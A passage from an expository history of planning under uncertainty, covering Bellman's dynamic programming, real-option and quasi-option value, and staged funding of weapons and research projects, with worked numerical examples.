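Richard Bellman, a mathematician who spent several summers at RAND before joining its staff in 1952, saw that such problems share one structure. The state is everything about the present situation that matters for the future, such as the amount of water left. The action is what the decision-maker does, such as releasing some of it. Each action has an immediate cost and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a new state. If V(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x onwards, then

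V(x) = minimum over actions a of [ immediate cost of a in state x + expected value of V(next state) ].

For problems about gains, the maximum replaces the minimum. Bellman called the method dynamic programming. It rests on his principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the later decisions in a best plan must be the best ones for the state it led to. An engineer who has solved the problem for the final two months can therefore reuse that solution when planning the final three.

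Suppose demand in each of the last two months is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the engineer sees each month's demand before releasing water. Working backwards gives these instructions for the earlier month.

| Water in reservoir | Release if demand is 1 | Release if demand is 3 | Expected cost over both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

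With 2 units in the reservoir and a demand of 1, the engineer should burn coal and keep all the water. Coal costs only 1 that month, and keeping both units lowers the expected cost of the last month from 2 to 0.5.

If we add an earlier month, with 3 units of water and a demand of 2, the engineer needs only the last column of the table to decide how much to save. The total is 0 + 6.25 = 6.25 for saving 1 unit, 1 + 3.75 = 4.75 for saving 2 and 4 + 1.75 = 5.75 for saving all 3, so saving 2 is best because it gives the lowest total.

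The table is a policy because it gives an action for every state the engineer might reach, whereas a schedule would fix the releases in advance. With 3 units in the reservoir, the expected cost is 1.75 under the policy, but at least 2.5 if the engineer has to fix the next release before seeing the demand. *Le Plan ou l'Anti-hasard* (Massé, 1965) uses "programme" for choices made once and for all and "strategy" for choices that depend on events. Massé had already written in 1946 that he used to look for a result and now looked only for a rule.

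The Air Force, too, wanted a rule. *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007) describes how Bellman applied his method to allocating atomic bombs, stocking spare parts and controlling guided missiles. He found that it was often easier to start with a plausible policy and improve it than to calculate the lowest possible cost first.

How new Bellman's work was depends on what one emphasises. Aam's (2016) history of water-value methods, *Opprinnelsen til vannverdiberegningen*, reports the engineer Anders Gjelsvik's judgement that Massé's 1944 equation is the same as Bellman's. Girlich's *A Study of some Early Investigations into Controlled Stochastic Processes* also credits Massé's 1946 book with a principle of optimality. Arrow said in 1957 that Massé and Wald had explicitly recognised the principle, but that Bellman was the first to see how general it was.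 That seems fair, since Massé had solved the reservoir problem, while Bellman gave planners a way to set up problems that neither Massé nor Wald had considered.

### What changed on the way

In Wald's problem, an action only provides evidence. When the engineer pays for a test, the result changes the probability that the left valve is faulty, but the valves and the cost of replacing the wrong one stay the same, so the state is that probability. In the reservoir problem, an action changes the resources left. Water released this month is unavailable next month, so the state has to include the amount of water stored.

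The early planning models also left out learning from experience. Arrow and colleagues assumed that the storekeeper already knows the probabilities of different levels of demand, so a busy week in their model uses up stock but gives no reason to expect another busy week. They cited Wald only on the problem of adjusting S and s while learning those probabilities, which they said they would not attempt. They took the general form of the decision from Wald, through Arrow's earlier work, but not his treatment of evidence.

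Bellman's equation can cover both if the state includes the decision-maker's beliefs as well as the remaining stock. Suppose the reservoir holds 2 units, demand this month is 3 and one more month remains. Saving one unit means burning coal that costs 3 now. If p is the chance that next month's demand is 3 instead of 1, the saved unit is worth 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p, so the engineer should save it if p is above 40 per cent. This month's high demand drains the reservoir, but if cold months tend to follow cold months, it is also a reason to raise p and therefore to keep more water.

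### Too many states

Wald's test for two simple hypotheses has one state variable, as does a single reservoir. According to Aam, planners in Norway usually divide a reservoir into 51 levels and the year into 52 weeks, which gives 2,652 values for a year. Massé had no computer, but by 1954 John Little, a doctoral student at MIT, had used one to apply dynamic programming to a hydroelectric system.

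Each further variable multiplies the number of states. Ten reservoirs with 51 levels each have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible combinations every week. Adding last month's rainfall, or a belief about the coming winter, multiplies that again. This exponential growth is called the "curse of dimensionality". The Norwegian planners usually deal with it by treating several reservoirs as one, which keeps the calculation manageable but cannot show which dam should release the water.

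Pereira and Pinto (1991) avoided the grid of levels. They approximated the future cost with straight-line pieces, whose slopes give the value of extra water, and tried the method on a system of 39 reservoirs. A grid with 51 levels for each reservoir would have about 4 × 10⁶⁶ points. The method suits reservoirs because each further unit of stored water usually saves less than the one before, so a moderate number of lines can follow the cost curve closely. It does not remove the difficulty of large grids for problems where savings do not diminish in this way.

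Other planners kept the many variables and gave up some of the flexibility. They used linear programming, a method for choosing many quantities at once within resource limits, when costs and resource use are proportional to those quantities. In the basic form of the method, planners make every choice at the start. Massé recounts how the French electricity company used linear programmes to decide which power stations to build. Its model grew from 4 unknowns in 1954 to 255 in a version solved in 1961.

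In 1955 George Dantzig, who had devised the standard method for solving linear programmes, introduced a model that lets the planner correct the plan after seeing demand. It separates the quantities that must be fixed beforehand from those that can be adjusted afterwards, and minimises their combined expected cost. In the two-month reservoir problem, the engineer decides how much water to save today and buys next month's coal after seeing the demand, at a total expected cost of 3. If the engineer had to order all the coal today and be sure of meeting the higher demand, the cheapest plan would cost 5.

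Dantzig's model works well with many variables but poorly with many stages, because the planner needs a separate set of adjustments for every possible history. If demand can take two values each month and only the first month's is known, there are 2,048 possible histories by the twelfth month. Bellman's dynamic programming treats all histories that lead to the same state as one. Dantzig's approach is therefore better for a planner with hundreds of quantities and one chance to adjust them, while Bellman's is better for one with a single stock and a decision every week.

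Both methods require a list of everything that might happen. Massé illustrated the difficulty with a motorist driving from Paris to Lyon, who plans to have lunch at Saulieu but will stop earlier, at Avallon, if he gets there after half past twelve. This policy covers ordinary delays but not a serious breakdown, which could happen anywhere on the road and last any length of time. When nobody can complete the list, Massé recommended committing only to the immediate step and leaving the later ones open to revision.

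As head of France's planning commission from 1959 to 1966, Pierre Massé had to apply this advice to a whole economy. The proposals for the Fifth Plan named a set of economic indicators and called for setting a critical level for each in advance. If an indicator crossed its level, a review would begin automatically, but the government would then decide what to do.

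## When does waiting or a small trial beat committing everything now?

Massé's advice to commit only to the immediate step has a drawback, because a project that starts later also delivers its benefits later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the planner can learn in the meantime and how hard it would be to undo a commitment made today.

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a project that will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Its worth is the value, when the project starts, of everything it will earn. The spending is an irreversible commitment, meaning the firm cannot recover it. The expected worth is 110, so committing now gains 10 on average.

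If the firm will learn in a year what the project is worth, it can wait and invest only if the value is 180. It then gains 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 40. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth 36.4 today, which is 26.4 more than investing now. Waiting saves an average of 30 by avoiding an even chance of losing 60, but costs 3.6 by delaying an even chance of gaining 80.

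### Three conditions for waiting

Waiting has this advantage only if the commitment is irreversible, information will arrive, and the information could change the choice. The table shows what happens when any one of these conditions fails.

| Version of the project | Gain from committing now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 36.4 |
| The firm can recover its 100, with interest | 40 | 36.4 |
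| No information arrives during the year | 10 | 9.1 |
| The project is worth 180 or 110 | 45 | 40.9 |

If the firm can recover its money, it can invest at once and withdraw if the project turns out badly. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows more generally that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment that the firm can fully reverse. Partial recovery is often not enough to make committing now the better choice. In this example, the firm would have to get back about 93 of its 100, in today's money.

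If no information arrives, the firm faces the same gamble a year later and has only lost time. In the last row, the firm learns something, but it would invest either way because even the worse outcome is worth more than 100.

When all three conditions hold, even a long wait can be worthwhile. The firm in the original example would do better to wait than to commit now even if the information took 14 years to arrive.

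### Land that nobody can restore

Kenneth Arrow returned to planning under uncertainty in the 1970s to study the loss of wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that its owner could develop now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no aversion to risk.

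Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. The owner preserves or develops the land in the first period. If the land is still intact in the second, the owner chooses again, after learning the benefits of each use. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown at first, B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserved land and B(1, θ) for that of developed land. The quasi-option value is

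E[ max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)} ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] },

where E means the expected value. In the first term the owner chooses after learning θ, and in the second before. The difference can never be negative, for the same reason that free evidence is never harmful in Good's theorem. It is the value of information to someone who has left the land alone in the first period. Someone who has already developed the land has no choice left for the information to improve.

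Quasi-option value differs from the full value of being able to postpone, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In the 180-or-40 project, a firm gains 9.1 if it commits today to investing next year, whatever it learns, and 36.4 if it waits until next year to decide. The quasi-option value is the difference, 27.3. The full option value is the difference between the gain from waiting and the most a firm could gain if it had to invest now or never. That firm would invest now and gain 10, so the option to postpone is worth 36.4 − 10 = 26.4.

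The gap is larger in Dixit and Pindyck's own example, a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. The widget sells for 200 this year and for either 300 or 100, with equal odds, from next year onwards. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates the values at a 10 per cent discount rate.

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Build now | 600 |
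| Decide now to build next year | 545 |
| Wait, then build only if the price is 300 | 773 |

The quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or about 227, while the option to postpone is worth 773 − 600, or 173. The difference is the cost of delay without learning. The firm loses sales of 200 by starting a year late but saves about 145 in interest on the building cost.

Fisher argued that the two option values were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found errors in his proof and split the full value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from pure postponement.

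The distinction can change a decision. Traeger (2013) gives an example in *What's the Option?* in which a project costs 1 and is worth either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Building now gains 1 on average. If a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain today, the quasi-option value is 0.45. An analyst who subtracted only this from the gain of 1 would recommend building. But a firm that waits can still build next year, which would gain 0.9 on average even if it learned nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, which is more than the gain of 1 from building now.

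Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their results for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. When a decision-maker can choose how much to commit and benefits are not proportional, the prospect of learning can increase the first commitment. A firm that buys machines now and hires workers after learning the price of its product may want extra machines to profit more from a high price. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue in reply that the general preference for flexibility still holds if one defines flexibility properly, since owning more machines can give a firm better choices later. They found true exceptions, but considered them special cases of little practical importance.

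Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's global benefits and growing scarcity. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents on average valued another year of learning before committing at more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

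### How far above its cost should a project be?

In the examples so far, all the information arrives at once. Often it keeps arriving, because the value of a project such as a mine or a patent changes every day. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (a 1982 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel derived the best time to invest in such a project. They begin with a canal that the government might build through Everglades National Park. The government can reverse a decision to wait, but not the damage from building.

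In their model, the firm can invest at any time at a fixed cost F. It knows the project's current worth V but not its future worth. V follows geometric Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose percentage changes have a constant mean α and variance σ² per year. The firm waits until V reaches some threshold C, then invests and gains C − F.

The remaining task is to discount that gain for the time the firm may have to wait. Because only percentage changes matter, the expected discount factor for a rise from 50 to 100 is the same as for a rise from 100 to 200. This makes the factor a power of the ratio V/C, so the expected value today of waiting for C is

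(C − F) × (V/C)ᵇ.

The exponent b is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r, where r is the discount rate. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = b(C − F), so the best threshold is

C = F × b/(b − 1).

Suppose the project's worth has no trend and the discount rate and variance are both 0.02, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 per cent a year. The equation becomes b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The table compares several thresholds when the cost is 100 and the current worth is 120.

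| Invest when the worth reaches | Gain at that point | Expected discount factor | Expected value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (now) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.64 | 32 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.16 | 32 |

The discount factor allows for the chance that the worth never reaches the threshold. From 120, the worth has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 200. Waiting for 200 is still best, because the firm loses nothing if the worth falls and the firm never invests.

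The exact threshold matters less than the decision to wait. A firm that uses a threshold of 150 or 300 instead of 200 gives up about a ninth of the best expected value, while one that invests as soon as the worth exceeds the cost gives up nearly half. That helps because firms can only estimate the quantities that determine the threshold. Doubling the variance to 0.04, which McDonald and Siegel give as typical of the stock market, raises the threshold from 2 to 2.6 times the cost. If the variance stays at its original level but the worth falls by an average of 5 per cent a year, the threshold is only about 1.2 times the cost.

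McDonald and Siegel point to two limits of the model. It assumes that the right to invest never expires, but some rights, such as patents, do. A firm whose right expires tomorrow should invest if the project is worth any more than it costs. The simple version also assumes that investors are risk-neutral. If they are not, and the project tends to do badly when the stock market does, greater uncertainty also raises the return they demand, which can make the right to invest less valuable.

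The theory has some support from actual decisions. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared it with investments by Canadian copper mines and found that it explained how much capacity the mines added and when.

### Why only bad news matters

According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from a mistaken commitment. That loss is the chance that news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. For the 180-or-40 project, delay costs 3.6 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 60, or 30, so the investor should wait.

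This rule does not depend on the size of the possible good news. In the widget example, a factory built now and one built next year both earn the high price from next year onwards, so raising that price adds the same amount to either plan. If the high price were 3,000 instead of 300, building now would gain 14,100 on average, but waiting would still gain 173 more. A much smaller rise in the low price, from 100 to 135, would make it better to build at once.

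A large expected gain is therefore a poor reason to hurry, and a small one can justify committing now if the project is unlikely to turn out to be a mistake. In *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, Maoz (2004) also concludes that a price ceiling that affects only profits above the level at which a firm would invest lowers the project's value but does not change when the firm invests.

The principle is exact only when the cost of delay does not depend on the size of the good outcome. In the widget example, waiting costs the firm one year's sales at a price it already knows. In the 180-or-40 project, waiting postpones all the earnings, so a larger good outcome makes delay more expensive. If the good outcome were worth more than 760, the firm should commit now.

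Bernanke used the rule to explain slumps in investment. Suppose energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Energy-saving machines will be a mistake if the cartel collapses, and energy-intensive ones will be if it survives. Firms may then buy neither until they learn more, even if both kinds of machine look profitable on average. But uncertainty gives them a reason to wait only if they expect to learn more soon.

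This suggests that a government can encourage investment by removing doubts about future policy. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* argues that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or lower interest rates.

### When it is better to act early

The firm whose project will be worth either 180 or 40 has assumed that the opportunity will still be there next year. If a rival may take it first, the gain from waiting is 36.4 multiplied by the chance that the project is still available. Committing now gains 10, so waiting is better only if the chance of losing the project is below about 72 per cent.

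That figure assumes the rival is equally likely to take a good project or a bad one. A rival with early access to the same information would take only good ones. Since half of all projects are bad, the overall chance of losing the project to such a rival need only reach about 36 per cent before committing now is better. A firm should therefore estimate how often it would lose good projects.

In McDonald and Siegel's model, a competitor's invention could make the project worthless at any moment. The yearly chance of this affects the investment threshold as much as an equal increase in the discount rate would. In the case where, without this threat, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, a 10 per cent yearly chance lowers the threshold to 1.33 times the cost, so even a serious threat does not justify investing as soon as the worth exceeds the cost.

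Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two opposed irreversibilities. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait, but warming that occurs while governments wait is also impossible to undo, which is a reason to act. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot determine whether to wait or act.

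Using the project's numbers, suppose that spending 100 on cutting emissions prevents damage worth 180 if warming is serious and 40 if it is mild, with equal odds. Waiting a year to find out which is true is better than acting now only if, when warming is serious, the delay allows less than 58 of that damage to happen. If finding out takes ten years, the limit falls to 28. To decide, governments would need to know how fast the damage accumulates and how soon research will reveal its scale. The OECD adds that nobody has reliable probabilities for some of the worst outcomes, although waiting may help to establish them.

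### When information comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption fits a wilderness, where scientists can keep studying the plants, but not a new product that nobody has tried to sell. If information comes only from investing, a firm that waits a year will know no more than it does now.

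A small trial can then be better than either waiting or committing everything. Suppose the firm can build a tenth of the 180-or-40 project for 10 and learn from the results within a year what the rest is worth. The trial itself gains 1 on average. Half the time, the firm then spends the other 90 to build the rest of the project, which is worth 162. This gain of 72 adds 32.7 to the expected value today.

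| Plan | Information arrives by itself | Information comes only from investing |
|---|---|---|
| Commit 100 now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 36.4 | 9.1 |
| Spend 10 now, then decide on the other 90 | 33.7 | 33.7 |

If information arrives by itself, the trial is slightly worse than waiting because it risks 10 to learn what waiting would reveal anyway. If information comes only from investing, the trial gains more than three times as much as committing everything. Even a trial at half the full scale would gain 23.2.

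These figures hold only if a small version earns its proportional share and perfectly predicts the rest, and many trials do neither. Suppose the trial earns nothing and predicts the outcome correctly only 80 per cent of the time. The project's expected worth is then 152 after a favourable result and 68 after an unfavourable one, so the firm invests only after a favourable result. This plan gains 23.6 before paying for the trial, so it is better than committing now if the trial costs less than 13.6. A perfect trial that earned nothing would be worth up to 26.4.

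Learning by investing can even justify a first step that loses money on average. If a project is equally likely to be worth 140 or 40, committing 100 now loses 10 on average, and building a tenth of it loses 1. But the trial also gives the firm an even chance of going on to spend 90 on something worth 126. Including that chance, the trial gains 15.4 on average, though an analyst who counted only the trial's own earnings would reject it.

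*Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) studies a gradual version of this problem, in which an investor buys a project in equal instalments. The project is either good or bad, and the investor watches a noisy stream of results while deciding when to buy. Each purchase also immediately reveals some of the project's past results. The main application is a company takeover, where a buyer who becomes an insider can see things the public accounts leave out, such as the quality of the staff.

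Each instalment is worth its own expected return plus the expected value of the later purchases, given what the investor will learn from this one. Tolonen-Weckström works backwards from the last instalment, which has no later purchases to inform. At every stage, the best rule is to buy once the probability that the project is good reaches a threshold.

Unlike Wald's test, this rule needs no lower threshold, because watching is free and waiting only delays the return. If each month of watching cost money, the investor would also need a point at which to give up.

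## When should a research project be funded one stage at a time?

A firm that has paid for half the development of a jet engine has nothing to sell, unlike a buyer who takes over a company in instalments and owns something after each purchase. Each stage of development must therefore justify its cost through the information it provides and the progress it makes toward completion.

Burton Klein and William Meckling, who studied weapons development at RAND, argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958) that a developer should begin with a course of action compatible with many end products and narrow the choice as work proceeds, rather than choose among specific end products at the outset. Brady, Davies and Nightingale (2012), in *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects*, call the article a classic that was long overlooked before project management researchers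 returned to it.

### When early work is worth paying for

Burton Klein argued in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) that a project is worth funding in stages only if early, cheap work removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose development costs $100 million. If nobody can improve on the first estimates without spending all of it, the developer can only decide whether to take the gamble. If $15 or $20 million would narrow the estimates considerably, the developer should spend that first. Klein compared this to solving a crime, where the task is to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply.

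His main example was the jet engine. Serious problems can appear after a developer has spent more than $150 million. But testing a preliminary model of the novel parts costs perhaps $5 to $15 million and predicts the engine's performance much better than a design study does. By the time the developer has paid a third to a half of the total, they can usually tell whether the engine will be good.

To see what such a test is worth, suppose an engine costs 150 to develop, has one chance in three of being good, and is worth 400 if good and nothing otherwise. The early test costs 10, which is included in the 150.

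| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Commit the full 150 | −17 |
| Spend 10 on a test that is always right, then decide | 77 |
| Spend 10 on a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, then decide | 41 |
| Spend 75 before learning whether the engine is good, then decide | 33 |

The developer should reject the project if it would learn whether the project works only after spending the whole budget, but learning even halfway through makes the project worth starting.

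### What the weapons records show

Klein drew on about fifty case studies of military projects and a few civilian ones. According to *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958), the RAND work covered many of the postwar American fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems.

Plans changed in most of these cases. Of 24 weapon systems, only three kept the engine their designers first chose, and nine had three or more different engines at one time or another. In a closer study of six fighters, five airframes needed extensive modification and three planes ended up with a different military role. Only one had both the parts and the role its planners intended.

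Changing plans show that the first estimates were poor, but staging also requires the estimates to improve early enough to be useful. Klein tested this in two ways, first with 35 estimates of completion dates from eight missile programmes. He divided each error by the time actually remaining, so a five-year error made ten years before completion counts the same as a one-year error made two years before. Without this adjustment, the errors would almost have to shrink as completion approached. The estimates improved fairly continuously in seven of the programmes, and in five of those the relative error fell very rapidly. In the eighth, the estimates got worse after development began and improved only late.

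The second test used 71 cost observations from 22 aircraft and missile systems, which Klein sorted by stage of development and by how ambitious the project was. He expected errors to be smaller at later stages and larger for more ambitious projects. Nine of twelve comparisons went in the predicted direction. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the chance of getting at least nine would be 7.3 per cent, but they share data, so this figure is only a rough guide. Klein called the results preliminary, but noted that the few differences large enough to be roughly significant all went in the predicted direction. Robert Summers later published the full analysis, using 68 estimates from 22 systems, in *Cost estimates as predictors of actual weapon costs* (1965).

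Klein measured progress in time because he lacked spending figures for many programmes. Measuring by time probably understates his case. Early stages are relatively cheap, so a programme halfway through its schedule has typically spent much less than half its budget.

A companion paper, Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), measured the size of the errors by comparing the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 items of equipment. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the quantity ordered. The table gives the average ratio of the latest estimate to the earliest.

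| Technical advance sought | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Among the projects attempting a large advance, actual cost ranged from about 1 to 14.7 times the estimate on the first analyst's figures. If every project cost three times its estimate, a planner could correct the estimates by tripling them, without any testing. But when the ratio varies this much, a planner can't use a standard multiplier to identify which projects will far exceed their estimates.

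The weakest part of Klein's evidence is his claim about success. In almost all the outstanding programmes, he wrote, the developer began with a loose definition of the system, tested crude hardware early and tried several approaches to hard problems. He saw the same habits at Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce, the two most successful makers of jet engines. But his colleagues' study of how companies run development began with successful firms, because those were more willing to supply information. If 80 per cent of developers test hardware early and it makes no difference, about 80 per cent of the successful ones will still have tested early. Only a comparison with similar projects that did not use these methods could show that the methods caused the success.

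### Scherer's objection

Frederic Scherer, who was studying weapons programmes at Harvard, replied in a comment published with Klein's paper that a developer learns different things at different speeds. In his data, doubts about technical feasibility and performance fell sharply at the start, while predictions of time and cost improved at a roughly steady rate. Doubts about reliability, running costs and military usefulness mostly lasted until late in the project. Early testing therefore helps most when the main question is whether a radical idea will work. For a minor improvement to a working product, the main question may be reliability, which a cheap early test may not reveal.

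Klein's own radar cases support Scherer here. In ten of twelve programmes, the developer spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, and Klein thought radar developers had probably spent much more on reliability than on all other problems combined. The test came early in the spending, but most of the difficulties still had to be found and fixed afterwards.

Scherer also thought Klein had blamed technology for changes that people had made. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems accounted for less than 30 per cent of the overruns in time and cost. One fighter went through four engines, but the first was dropped because a higher-priority aircraft needed it, and the planners had known from the start that they might use any of the four. Klein answered that a cause can look foreseeable in hindsight even if no one could have foreseen it. He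 added that the fighter developed with the greatest urgency and the largest initial funding needed the most extensive modifications.

Scherer and Klein disagreed partly about when development begins. Scherer wanted firm constraints, because a 12-cubic-foot navigation system will not fit into a 9-cubic-foot space. Klein agreed that such constraints become necessary once the main technical doubts are settled, but he counted the work before that point as development too. Their advice is compatible if the developer keeps the design open while testing the novel parts and fixes it before the parts have to fit together. Thomas Glennan (1965), in *Issues in the Choice of Development Policies*, concluded from further RAND studies that no single policy is right for every project.

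Later studies give each side some support. Harman's *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (1971) found that errors in cost estimates in the 1950s and 1960s were related to the technical advance sought and the length of development, as Klein would expect. RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, a study of 35 mature programmes, attributed more than two thirds of cost growth to decisions, mostly about quantities, requirements and schedules. That favours Scherer, although officials may change requirements because of what they have learned.

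*An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues, 1993), the largest of these studies, covers 197 programmes and gives weaker evidence that early stages improve cost estimates. Costs averaged about 20 per cent above estimates, whether those were made at the planning stage or at the start of full development. The average error fell to about 2 per cent for estimates made at the start of production, but the spread of errors did not narrow much.

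Programmes that built prototypes overran by 26 per cent on average, and those that did not by 16 per cent. Drezner and colleagues suggest this may be because developers build prototypes mainly for riskier projects. The overrun was 23 per cent when the prototype came before full development and 37 per cent when it came later. However, the programmes with late prototypes were also smaller, and small programmes tend to overrun more.

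Overruns are a poor measure of what staging achieves. The comparison covers only programmes that were at least three years into full development, so it leaves out any that were cancelled earlier because of a bad prototype. The main purpose of an early test is to drop such projects before they cost much.

### A rule for continuing

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when a planner should pay for the next stage. In their model the planner pays costs as they arise, receives the benefit only at completion and can drop the project at any point. The stages come in a fixed order, so the only choice is to stop or go on. Three further assumptions make an exact answer possible:

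- At every stage, the planner's beliefs about the final benefit follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- σ is proportional to C, the expected cost of finishing the project from that stage.
- The planner can review the project continuously.

The benefit excludes development costs and can be negative, for instance if the new technology turns out worse than the one it would replace. The standard deviation measures only the uncertainty that the remaining work will resolve.

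The planner should continue if and only if

C ≤ E[ Y | Y ≥ μ ],

where Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. It equals σ times the height of the standard normal curve at μ/σ, divided by the area under the curve to the right of that point.

Suppose finishing will cost 10 and σ is 10. If the expected benefit is 5, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.352/0.309, or 11.4, so the planner should continue. If the expected benefit is 0, the right-hand side is 8.0, so the planner should stop. The two sides are equal when the expected benefit is about 3, and this cut-off falls quickly as the uncertainty grows.

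| Standard deviation of the benefit | Continue if the expected benefit is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

A planner who had to decide once and for all would need an expected benefit above 10 in every row.

### Where the rule comes from

The derivation is a continuous form of backward induction. Let V be the project's value if the planner makes the best decisions from now on. While the project is worth continuing, V equals its expected value after the next small piece of work, minus the cost of that work. Roberts and Weitzman's solution to this equation can be written as

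V = μ − C + K × E[ max(Y − μ, 0) ].

The first part, μ − C, is the value of committing to finish the project and use the result. The rest is the option value of being able to stop. The expectation is the average loss avoided by declining to use a finished project whose benefit is negative. If the planner could decline only after paying for the whole project, K would be 1. Stopping earlier also saves development costs, which makes K larger.

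Two conditions at the cut-off determine K and the rule. First, V is zero there, because the planner is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Second, V must rise from zero gradually, with no corner. If there were a corner, a planner at the cut-off could pay for a small piece of work, keep the gain if the news was good and stop if it was bad. For a small enough piece, the average gain would exceed the cost, so the planner would prefer to continue, which contradicts the first condition.

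Raising μ by one unit raises μ − C by one and lowers the expectation by the probability that Y is at least μ, so K times that probability must equal 1 for V to be flat at the cut-off. The expectation equals that probability times (E[Y | Y ≥ μ] − μ). Substituting both into the formula gives V = E[Y | Y ≥ μ] − C at the cut-off, and setting this to zero gives the rule.

K stays the same throughout the project because σ shrinks in proportion to C, which keeps the cut-off at a fixed number of standard deviations.

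### Why a negative expected benefit can deserve money

Roberts and Weitzman's simplest case is oil exploration. Even if drilling a field would lose money on average, a cheap seismic test can be worth buying because the owner will drill only if the result is good. A small trial can be worth buying for the same reason.

The same reasoning applies to long projects, with the information arriving gradually. In the next table finishing costs 10 and σ is 20.

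| Expected benefit | Commit to finishing and using the result | Pay for everything, then use the result only if it is good | Review throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 0 | −10 | −2.0 | 1.4 |
| −5 | −15 | −4.3 | 0.4 |

In the last two rows, a project is worth starting only if the planner can stop it along the way. Most such projects will end early, and the returns from the few that are completed have to cover the costs of the rest.

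When σ is twice C, a project with a negative expected benefit can qualify for funding, but it needs good news to keep that funding. The cut-off is −1.04 times the remaining cost. When 10 remains to be spent, the cut-off is −10.4, and a project with an expected benefit of −5 passes easily. When the remaining cost has fallen to 4.8, the cut-off has risen to about −4.99, so the planner should stop if the expected benefit is still −5, even though nothing has gone wrong. When σ equals C, the cut-off is positive and falls as work proceeds, so a project that passes at the start will keep passing if the news is average.

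High uncertainty can even make a longer project preferable. Doubling both the cost and the standard deviation in the last row raises the project's value from 0.4 to 1.6, because the planner pays the extra cost only if the early results are good enough.

Only uncertainty that research can resolve affects the rule, so calling a weak project uncertain is not enough to justify it. If the total standard deviation is 20 but development will resolve only enough to account for a standard deviation of 10, and the rest depends on a future market, the cut-off is 3, not −10.4. The rule also assumes that the planner will actually stop the project, which managers often find hard.

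### When the stages are optional

A firm about to launch a new product can choose whether to do more market research first. Roberts and Weitzman showed that the firm then needs two thresholds, as in Wald's test. It should launch the product if the expected benefit is above the upper threshold, drop it if the expected benefit is below the lower one, and pay for more research in between. The thresholds are equally far from zero. For example, if completing the research would cost 10 and σ is 20, they are about 16 and −16.

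The same rule applies to a choice between two designs, such as a coal-fired and a nuclear power station, if μ is the difference between their expected benefits. Research is worth most when the two designs look equally good, as with the two valves at even odds. But if a project is worth nothing until it is finished, a higher expected benefit is always a reason to continue.

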